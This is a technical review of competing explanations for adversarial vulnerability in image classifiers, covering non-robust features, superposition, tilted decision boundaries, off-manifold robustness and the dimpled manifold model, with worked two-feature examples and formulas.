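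Wallace (2019) offered a different explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, found that it still did well on ordinary test images, and regarded the relabeling experiment as another case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied with the example of a fairly accurate model that may connect green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that error learns the same connection, which helps it on real photographs because many frogs do sit on something green. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since the new network does learn from the old model's errors but can only do well on the test set if those errors come from patterns that real images contain.

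The formal definition of a non-robust feature includes cases that the experiments rule out. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that adding a fragile but useless pattern to a robust, useful one gives a combination that counts as a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considered the definition empty because every dataset has such features. But these combinations could not have produced the shifted-label result. PGD would reverse only the useless part, so the useful part would still indicate the original class and the new network would learn the wrong answers.

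### What appears when many perturbations are averaged

Ilyas and colleagues describe the useful patterns as incomprehensible to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found that some of what the perturbations contain becomes recognizable once the noise is removed. They assumed that each network's perturbation contains an incomplete version of a recognizable pattern, plus noise that differs from network to network. Averaging the perturbations across networks should then cancel the noise and fill in the missing parts of the pattern.

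Menn and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten copies with slight random noise, ran an untargeted attack on each copy with each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. People saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast increased, and chose one of the 20 classes. Each of four groups of 12 people judged 50 perturbations. After discarding the best and worst score in each group, Menn and colleagues calculated that people had named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

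People were not shown perturbations from single networks for comparison, but a VGG-16 network was tested on both kinds. It classified 5.5% of the single-network perturbations and 56.0% of the averaged ones as the original class. Averages made without the added random noise also showed recognizable shapes, though less clearly.

The averaged perturbations were also better attacks. Menn and colleagues rescaled all perturbations so that every pixel value changed by 0.02. Those from a single ResNet-50 lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. Much of this effect came from the recognizable region inside the object's outline. Applying only that part of the averaged perturbation lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while applying only the part outside the outline, which covered a slightly larger area, lowered it to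 between 60.6% and 69.0%.

But the 80.7% figure concerns the original class. In an untargeted attack, the perturbation mostly contains a faint negative of the object, which lowers its contrast. If the network now calls a dog a frog, this is evidence that the perturbation hides the dog, but not evidence that it adds a frog. Menn and colleagues found added features mainly in targeted attacks, and they showed examples of these but did not test whether the features could be recognized. Averaged perturbations gave a Siamese cat orange fur and stronger stripes when the target was a tiger, and gave a hen a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock. They deliberately chose similar classes because there are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so the perturbations differ between networks and averaging cancels them out.

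Standard models' perturbations must therefore also contain faint traces of recognizable features, since their average can only contain what they contain on average. Menn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes these features visible because it penalizes large gradients, which discourages noise that enlarges the gradient without improving accuracy. Still, a single robust model can turn a dog into something that looks like a bird, whereas combining 270 standard models has so far only enlarged a hen's crest.

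Menn and colleagues also partly explain the relabeling experiment by suggesting that the new network may have learned from faint but human-recognizable features of the target class. This fits the random-label set, where Goh found leakage, but is less convincing for the shifted-label set, where a faint frog would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog under the same label. Goh found no sign of this, though a test using ten linear features could easily miss it.

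### Interference between stored features

Another line of research looks for the cause in how a network stores features. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a list of n numbers, h. In the usual simplified picture, each feature has its own direction fᵢ in this n-dimensional space, and an image activates it with strength aᵢ, so that h = Σ aᵢfᵢ. If all directions have length 1, the network reads off feature j as

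fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is zero if all the feature directions are at right angles, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. A network that stores more than n features has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well on ordinary images because few features are active at once, so the interference stays small.

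An attacker can make the interference between overlapping features large. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.05. The target feature's activation then rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although nothing in the image corresponds to that feature. The perturbation would look like noise because it mixes traces of 100 unrelated features.

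Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in 2022 with a toy model, which Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended. The network has to squeeze 100 input features x through 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes small amounts of interference. The network learns to store more features when each one is zero most of the time. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data with different shares of zeros and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

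Adversarially training the same networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs lowered the number of features per dimension at a given share of zeros. In one pair of networks examined closely, the average interference in the standard network was about twice that in the robust one.

The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 models that had been trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions chosen out of a large learned set, and it should do worse when more features overlap. Its error was lower for the more robust models. PGD also activated more of these directions, 351 in the last stage compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis knew of no explanation for the lower error other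 than reduced overlap, but less varied activations might also be easier to rebuild. They also had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the interference between features by placing a narrow layer just before the class scores. In a linear toy classifier, they could calculate the best perturbation exactly, and it is proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), where Wₑ maps the input to the narrow layer and wₜ and wₛ are the directions of the target and original classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Perturbations made for one network fooled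 a second network 98% of the time when the data forced both networks into the same arrangement of directions, and 5% when it did not.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on photographs. When PGD turned a truck into a car, for example, it also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score, as the overlaps between class directions would predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten. However, the two-dimensional network classified badly, with 58.7% clean accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

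### Does adversarial training remove features?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected superposition with non-robust features. In the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard networks did, shrinking the weights for those features almost to zero. The dropped features also interfered more with the rest, or at least were less neatly opposed to them. Elimadi measured this after training, when a dropped feature has almost no weight left and its direction means little, so high interference may not be why the network dropped it.

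In another experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be non-robust by multiplying 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the standard network kept all 100 at two of those levels. This is unsurprising, because the network could not have made the weak features robust. The attack budget, a tenth of the average input length, is roughly 1 here, about five times the highest value a weak feature can take. The toy networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so the result is at most a model of what happens in an image classifier.

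Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features in a layer from each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Eight equally active features give F = 8, and the value is lower if a few of them dominate. F divided by the number of neurons measures superposition. Adversarial training as much as doubled F in small networks trained to distinguish two classes. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

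This seems to conflict with the ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis, but they used ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes and so leaves a network of the same size less capacity for each class. The two groups also measured superposition differently, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoders work. The results of Bereska and colleagues do show that a network can become robust without storing fewer features. Non-robust features could still disappear in wide networks if a larger number of robust features replaced them.

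### Where the explanations disagree

These studies all fit the idea that perturbations transfer between networks that have something in common. When Nakkiran removed what eleven networks shared, the perturbations stopped fooling new networks, and new networks learned nothing from them. Menn and colleagues made perturbations both stronger and recognizable by keeping what 270 networks shared. Stevinson and colleagues increased transfer by making two networks arrange their features in the same way.

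Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility of non-robust features to the data, because a small change to the pixels reverses the pattern itself. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. If this overlap, called superposition, were the main cause, a network with enough capacity to keep its features separate should become robust through ordinary training on ordinary photographs. Extra capacity would not help if the data were the main cause.

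The evidence doesn't settle whether superposition or non-robust features in the data make standard models vulnerable. The toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues became immune once it had enough dimensions, but its data contained no non-robust features. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 values in its last representation for 1,000 ImageNet classes, yet its robust accuracy is 0%. That counts against crowding among the class directions as the whole explanation, although the network may use far fewer dimensions than it has, and earlier layers may be crowded too. The robust dataset favors the data explanation, because changing only the images made the same kind of network more robust. Measuring whether training on those images also lowers superposition would be more decisive, but Gorton and Lewis did not do this.

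The relabeling experiment is the hardest result to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from these. But if a perturbation raised the frog score only by activating traces of ships and trucks that happen to overlap with "frog" in the first network, a new network trained on such images would learn to connect those traces with frogs. This would not help it recognize a real frog. To reach 43.7% accuracy on unaltered photographs, the new network must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also appear in real images of the target classes. Interference may still explain why a small perturbation has such a large effect on the first network.

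## Theories of why robust perturbations point at other classes

Non-robust features help explain why the perturbations of standard models look like noise, but not why following a robust model's gradient makes an image look like another class. Most theories of that second effect are geometric and compare the gradient's direction with the direction in which real images of two classes differ. A two-feature example shows how robust training can align these directions.

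### A worked example with two features

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and each input has a broad feature and a faint one. The broad feature averages 2 in class A and −2 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The faint feature averages 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed. The broad feature is like a visible difference between two kinds of object, and the faint one is like a weak but very regular pattern in the pixels. The class averages are four standard deviations apart on each feature, so both features are equally informative, and a classifier using just one of them would be 97.7% accurate.

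A linear classifier computes w·x and answers A if the result is positive. Let μ be the average of class A, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which here simply holds the two variances, 1 and 0.0025. The classifier's accuracy is

Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is highest for w = Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each average by the variance of the feature. The weights are then 2/1 = 2 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, a ratio of 1 to 20.

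An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move w·x toward the wrong answer by ε‖w‖, so accuracy under attack is

Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) )

For ε = 0.5, a ratio of about 1 to 0.2 maximizes this. The table compares these two classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average is closer to the input.

| | Most accurate | Best against ℓ2 0.5 | Nearest-centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
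| Weights (broad : faint) | 1 : 20 | 1 : 0.20 | 1 : 0.05 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.001% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the averages | 84° | 9° | 0° |
| Distance from a class average to the boundary | 0.20 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the shortest path across the boundary runs along that vector. For the most accurate classifier, a step of 0.2 from the average of class A ends at (1.99, −0.10). The faint feature now has the value expected for class B, but the broad feature has barely changed and is still four standard deviations from B's average. Similarly, a perturbed photograph can still show a dog when a standard model classifies it as a frog.

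Crossing the robust classifier's boundary takes a step of 1.98, which ends at (0.06, −0.29). Most of the movement is now in the broad feature, from A toward B. But the step overshoots in the faint feature, where 95% of class B lies between about −0.2 and 0, and −0.29 is almost four standard deviations below B's average. A step of 4 in the same direction, about the distance between the two averages, ends at (−1.92, −0.69). The broad feature is then typical of B, but the faint one is twelve standard deviations too low. A robust perturbation can therefore point toward another class without producing a realistic member of it.

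Training against larger perturbations would turn the gradient further toward the line between the class averages. The gradient becomes exactly parallel to that line only when the perturbations reach half the distance between the averages, and no linear classifier can do better than chance against attacks of that size.

### Theorems on simple data

Ilyas and colleagues proved a general result for two Gaussian classes with averages μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, in any number of dimensions. Their standard learner fits the average and covariance that make the training inputs most probable. Their robust learner does the same after an attacker has applied the worst ℓ2 perturbation to each input. For budgets below some threshold, the robust learner still finds the correct averages, but it replaces the covariance with

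Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that shrinks as the budget grows. Strictly, this solves a slightly relaxed problem, which approaches the original one exponentially fast as the number of dimensions grows.

Without an attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives Σ. With 1/λ = 0.25, the variance of the broad feature in the example rises from 1 to 1.46, and that of the faint feature rises from 0.0025 to 0.28, about a hundred times its true value. The ratio of the weights changes from 1:20 to about 1:0.26. Unlike the classifier in the table, this learner does not maximize accuracy under attack, but its gradient changes direction in the same way.

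Ilyas and colleagues also proved that the largest angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages, over all choices of averages, is smaller for the robust learner. With the example's covariance and 1/λ = 0.25, this maximum is 84° for the standard classifier and 43° for the robust one. The averages in the example produce the largest possible angle for the standard classifier. If the classes differed only in the broad feature, the standard gradient would already lie exactly along the line between the averages, so robust training could not improve the alignment.

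Ilyas and colleagues see the attack's norm as a prior imposed on the classifier. Measured by the data, a change of 0.2 in the faint feature is as significant as a change of 4 in the broad one, but the ℓ2 norm gives equal weight to a unit change in either. Robust training combines the two measures, and the perturbation budget used in training determines how much each counts.

The turn costs two percentage points of clean accuracy in the example. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some such cost is unavoidable in their artificial problem, which has one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. If the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has at most

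pδ / (1 − p)

accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of twice the weak features' average. For p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% under attack. Even the classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, is fragile here, so more training data would not help. They also proved that adversarial training leads a linear classifier to rely on the strong feature.

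However, the trade-off depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which some classifiers are both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is both accurate and robust. A gradient can therefore turn toward the other class without the classifier losing accuracy.

### Tilted boundaries

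Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already described this geometry for standard classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measured the angle between a linear classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. In their example, this angle was 84° for the most accurate classifier.

Their test for adversarial examples uses mirror images. If c is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and d(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary, the mirror image of x is

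m(x) = x − 2d(x)c

An image's mirror image across a linear classifier's decision boundary is the nearest input with the opposite score. A classifier has no adversarial examples, in the strict sense, if the mirror images of each class are exactly the members of the other. This holds in a constructed problem where the left half of every image is random noise and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so mirroring an image swaps black and white in its right half and produces a genuine member of the other class.

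Boundaries can move far from this ideal at little cost to accuracy. Suppose the data vary much less in one direction than in another, with r as the ratio of the standard deviations. If a boundary tilts toward the thin direction, from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂, the share of normally distributed inputs that change class is

(1/π) · [ arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁) ]

With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers. If the class averages do not differ in the thin direction, the tilt also brings them about six times closer to the boundary. Perturbations that cross the tilted boundary mostly follow the thin direction, so they lead away from the data.

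A boundary may tilt because the thin direction contains useful information, as in the two-feature example, or because the classifier is fitting chance patterns in the training set. Tanay and Griffin found both when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with different levels of regularization, a penalty on large weights. With the strongest regularization, the deviation angle was 4° and the weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. Weaker regularization increased the angle, and test error fell at first. But at the weakest settings, the angle reached 83°, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights looked like noise.

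This led Tanay and Griffin to suggest that the noise-like perturbations of deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting. The relabeling experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because networks trained on such perturbations could classify new photographs. One of Tanay and Griffin's own results also counts against it, because it suggests that a strongly tilted boundary can be accurate. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the deviation angle rose to 86°, yet test error was 1.2%, slightly better than without rescaling.

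Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. The gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it points from one class to the other. They tested this with small networks and two Gaussian classes in two dimensions. The standard network's boundary tilted along the direction in which the data varied least, and its perturbations led away from both classes. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 reduced the tilt, and 0.5 reduced it further. Perturbations of size 1 then moved points of one class into the region of the other.

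To test the idea on images, Kim and colleagues trained generative networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They used the distance between an image and its rebuilt version to estimate the image's distance from the data manifold, the thin set where natural images lie. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, perturbed images were closer to the manifold for robust models than for standard ones, and closest for models trained with the largest perturbation budgets. The test used large perturbations, with an attack budget 7.5 times the largest training budget on CIFAR-10 and three times the largest on MNIST. But a network that rebuilds images tends to remove noise, so the test may mainly detect that robust models' perturbations are smoother, which would not show that they resemble another class.

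### Robustness off the data manifold

Deep networks have curved boundaries, and natural images do not form two Gaussian clouds. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, replaces the broad and faint features with directions along the data manifold and directions away from it. The tangent space at an image x is the flat space that touches the manifold there. The matrix P projects any vector onto this space, which splits a noise vector u into an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part, u_off = u − Pu. Moving a short way along the manifold might turn a dog's head slightly, while moving off it would add something like static.

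Two ratios describe a model's behavior at x, where f is one of its outputs. The first compares its sensitivity to off-manifold noise with its sensitivity to all noise:

ρ₁ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

A model is relatively robust off the manifold if ρ₁ is small, and its gradient lies nearly along the manifold if ρ₂ is small. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise, the two ratios become equal as the standard deviation σ approaches zero.

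The result follows because, for very small noise, the change in f is the dot product of the gradient and the noise. For noise in all directions, the average square of this product is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. The σ² cancels in the ratio of these averages, leaving ρ₂.

If the broad feature in the two-feature example stands for the manifold, the off-manifold share of the gradient is 99.8% for the most accurate classifier and 4% for the robust one. Srinivas and colleagues estimated that the CIFAR-10 manifold has 128 dimensions, in a full space of 3,072. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off that manifold, and a picture of it would look like noise.

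### The optimal classifier and its background

The theorem does not explain why a model would be robust off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore considered the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the exact probability p(x | y) of every image x in every class y. For equally common classes, its gradient for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each term on the right is the direction in which the image becomes more probable as a member of one class. According to the proof, all these directions lie along the data manifold, so a weighted combination of them does too.

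Srinivas and colleagues then divided each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the part whose distribution does not depend on the class, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same kinds of places. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only a distractor. If the distractor contributes the same direction d to the gradient for every class, its total contribution is d − Σⱼ p(j | x)d, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Following the optimal gradient therefore changes the animal but not the background. They describe such a gradient as lying on the signal manifold.

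This would fit the pictures Tsipras and colleagues obtained, in which much of the background stays in place. However, some datasets have no distractor. In MNIST, the whole digit matters and the background is empty. In datasets with many varied classes, the background can indicate the class, as the sea does for a ship.

The proof also requires that the distractor carry no information about the class even when the signal is known, which the definitions don't guarantee. Suppose the class depends on whether two pixels match. Each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes, so the definition allows one of them to be the distractor, but the optimal classifier needs both.

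The assumption that all the directions lie along the manifold is also strong. In the two-feature example, the optimal, most accurate classifier has a gradient almost perpendicular to the thin bands that contain the data, because the bands are slightly offset, one at 0.1 and the other at −0.1. If both classes lay on the same band, the perpendicular parts of the gradient would cancel when the classifier compares the classes. The theorem applies when the classes share one manifold, but not when a faint offset between their manifolds reveals the class. A useful non-robust feature could take the form of such an offset.

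This explanation also doesn't cover the problem that Tsipras and colleagues analyzed, where each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the data have no thin directions. The optimal classifier for that problem is fragile in directions along which the data vary freely.

### From the optimal classifier to trained networks

Srinivas and colleagues used two hypotheses to connect the optimal classifier with real robust models. The first is that people find gradients meaningful if and only if the gradients lie on the signal manifold. The second is that robust models are more robust to perturbations off that manifold than along it, which is surprising because adversarial training allows perturbations of the same size in every direction.

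Their main argument for it uses gradient regularization, the penalty on large input gradients. Since the on-manifold and off-manifold parts are perpendicular, the training objective splits into

L + λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖²

where L is the classification loss and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. All training images lie on the manifold, and the network has to react to changes along it to tell the classes apart. Shrinking the on-manifold part therefore raises L, whereas shrinking the off-manifold part should cost nothing, and training can remove it first. This again assumes that off-manifold directions contain no information about the class.

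The argument is exact for linear models. If the data lie in a flat subspace, a weight component perpendicular to it does not change the model's output on any training image, so even a slight penalty on the weights removes it. Consistent with this, the classifiers in Tanay and Griffin's experiments tilted toward directions in which the digits varied slightly, but never toward directions in which they did not vary at all. Real images probably vary slightly in many directions, and the argument does not guarantee that the penalty removes weight components in those directions.

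The table lists the steps from robust training to a recognizable image of another class.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Robust training makes a network relatively robust off the manifold | Hypothesis, supported by an argument for linear models and by measurements |
| Relative robustness off the manifold puts the gradient along the manifold | Proved for very small noise |
| The optimal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold | Proved under the assumptions above |
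| Gradients on the signal manifold look meaningful to people | Hypothesis |
| Following the gradient over a long distance leads to an image of another class | Not covered by the theorems |

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged having no rigorous explanation for the first step, although their measurements on networks trained in several ways support it. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) came closer to a rigorous explanation for networks with a single hidden layer and two classes. They analyzed a close relative of adversarial training. Its objective is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights and a term for how far an attacker can push the output toward the wrong class. With one particular loss function, the attack term makes this objective the same as that of adversarial training.

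Lunk and colleagues let the number of images and neurons grow while the training budget shrinks toward zero at a suitable rate. They proved that a subsequence of the trained networks then converges to an optimal classifier f with the smallest possible value of

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖* p(x) dx + α[f]

Here p(x) is the density of the data, [f] measures how large the weights must be to represent f, and α is the ratio of the weight penalty to the training budget. The starred norm is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. Among equally accurate classifiers, this kind of training therefore favors one whose gradients are small on average.

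Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to set many entries to zero, so the theorem would explain why ℓ∞ training produces gradients concentrated on few pixels. Kim and colleagues had observed on real networks that gradients from ℓ∞ training were sparse but broken up, while those from ℓ2 training were smoother and less sparse.

The theorem does not complete the account of Srinivas and colleagues, because it requires the data to have positive density everywhere, and data on a thin manifold surrounded by empty space do not. Its perturbation budget also shrinks toward zero, so training only chooses among equally accurate classifiers. In the two-feature example, the most accurate boundary is unique, so a vanishing budget would not remove its 84° tilt. The tilt disappears only because a budget of 0.5 makes the faint feature unreliable.

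### Why a local result does not cover a long path

The theorem on off-manifold robustness describes the gradient at one natural image, but large-budget PGD soon moves away from that image. For PGD to produce a realistic bird, the gradient would have to point along the manifold at every intermediate image.

One obstacle is that a straight step along the tangent of a curved manifold leaves the manifold. On a sphere of radius R, a short tangent step of length s ends about s²/2R from the surface, so a step ten times longer ends about a hundred times further away. Srinivas and colleagues expect the manifold of images to be fairly smooth, which would extend the distance over which their result holds but not determine that distance. PGD takes many small steps and can follow a curve if the gradient turns with it, but small errors accumulate unless something pulls the image back toward the manifold.

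The optimal classifier's gradient does not necessarily pull an image toward more probable images. If static lowers an image's probability by the same factor among dog images and among bird images, removing the static does not change the probability that the image is a bird rather than a dog, so the corresponding terms in the gradient cancel. The gradient could provide this pull if the classifier's scores also measured how probable an image is, as in an energy-based interpretation, but this is an additional assumption.

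The gradient can also turn sharply between steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between successive input gradients during PGD. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for a model with a training budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for one with a budget of 0.2, which corresponds to a turn of about 79°. The second model was still far more robust to attacks of size 0.2, with 68.24% accuracy, and its gradients became more consistent later in the attack. The first gradient of a very robust model may therefore be a poor predictor of where a long path ends.

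Salvatore and colleagues looked instead at the regions where such paths end. They argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because a network's perceptual manifold, the set of images it accepts as examples of a concept, has far too many dimensions. When they sampled images from this set for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, the samples looked like noise even for a description such as "a photo of a bedroom".

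The average distance from a random point to a flat region depends on how many dimensions the region has. If the region spans 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random point is on average only about 15% as far from the region as from a given point inside it, such as the center. If it spans 300 dimensions, the figure is 95%. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds and that random images lie further from those manifolds, and their tests supported both predictions. With fewer dimensions, fewer kinds of change would lead into the bird region, and a larger share of those changes might involve bird features. But low dimension alone does not guarantee this, because a region of meaningless patterns could also have few dimensions.

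### Gradients that resemble the image itself

Some theories explain why a robust gradient resembles the image it starts from, which is a different effect. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of z·x. The distance from an image to its boundary is

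|x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image x and the gradient z. For images of a given length, a greater distance to the boundary therefore means a closer match between gradient and image.

A similar equation holds for networks with only ReLU activations and no constant offsets, if the distance is calculated from a linear approximation and the gradient from the difference between the two relevant class scores. In other networks, offsets and curvature weaken the link. Etmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different strengths of gradient regularization and found that the median match increased with median robustness. On MNIST, the match increased at first and then leveled off.

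This may explain why the gradient for a photograph of a dog shows the dog's outline. But a perturbation that only subtracts the photograph from itself makes the dog fainter without adding a beak or feathers.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this idea in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training image x, the gradient of every class score is a multiple of x. They proved that such a classifier reaches the lowest training loss possible under a limit on the size of its gradients and offsets. It is also as robust as possible at the training images, judging by a linear approximation and excluding solutions that barely respond to the input. The proof requires the data to be sparse, which means the classifier can change its loss on one training image without affecting its loss on the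 others.

In a perfectly normal-aligned classifier, the gradients for "bird" and "truck" at a training image of a dog would both be multiples of that image, so a first step toward either class could only make the photograph more or less intense. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust image classifiers produce different features for different target classes, so these classifiers cannot be fully normal-aligned. Walker and colleagues found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the alignment on MNIST. This fits their view that the theory applies when data are too scarce to reveal a manifold.

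Walker and colleagues' account shares a mechanism with that of Srinivas and colleagues. In a network without offsets, any part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the input x contributes nothing to the output at x, so ordinary training does not directly remove it. When training adds noise to the input, that part does affect the output, and a penalty on such changes removes it. Another class can appear only in Srinivas and colleagues' account, because it keeps all directions along the manifold, while Walker and colleagues' account keeps only the direction of the individual image.

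### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a different shape for the boundary between two classes, such as cats and guacamole. If the image manifold is a horizontal sheet in the middle of a box, they argue, the boundary is a second sheet that nearly coincides with it, rather than the vertical wall one might expect. This second sheet passes slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole.

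The boundary takes this shape in two phases during training. It first moves close to the whole image manifold, usually quickly, and then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. This is easier for a network than building a wall, because training only constrains the network's output on the manifold, so the network can use the many directions perpendicular to the manifold. If the output changes steeply in those directions, very shallow dimples are enough.

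The shortest way across the boundary is then up or down rather than toward the other class. A perturbation in such a direction looks like noise because it spreads over many pixels. In an ImageNet photograph, a random perturbation of length 1 changes pixel values by a root mean square of only about 0.0026.

According to the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. PGD moves the training images off the manifold, so the boundary has to stay further from the manifold. The distance to the boundary along the manifold hardly changes, so movement along the manifold makes up a larger share of the gradient. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why robust perturbations partly resemble the target class. They argue that the overall boundary remains similar and that a somewhat larger step off the manifold would still fool the network.

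They tested the model by splitting PGD perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, using autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild images) to estimate the manifold. In their examples, the off-manifold part was almost enough to change the answer by itself, while the smaller on-manifold part had little effect on the scores. Yet the on-manifold part looked meaningful, opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2 and turning the ground around an airplane blue when the target class was "ship". When they restricted PGD to the manifold, it needed much larger perturbations, which also showed features of the target class. On ImageNet, the visible changes were much weaker.

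These results support the idea that robust training reveals something already present in the gradient, but they do not establish that deeper dimples are the reason. If the boundary is roughly flat near an image, the gradient's component in any direction is inversely proportional to the distance to the boundary in that direction. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away off the manifold and 4 away along it. The off-manifold component is then 20 times the on-manifold one. Deepening the dimple to 2 still leaves it twice as large, so the perturbation would look mostly like noise. The on-manifold component dominates only when the dimple is deeper than the distance to the boundary along the manifold, and at that depth the boundary is no longer close to the manifold. A curved boundary could behave differently, but the model does not specify how.

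Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of the relabeling experiment. PGD pushes the cats down through the boundary and the guacamole up through it, and each image receives the opposite label. A new network trained on these images has to place its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. Real cats and guacamole lie on the original sheet, so they end up on the correct sides. This works even if the up and down directions are unrelated to cats or guacamole in real photographs.

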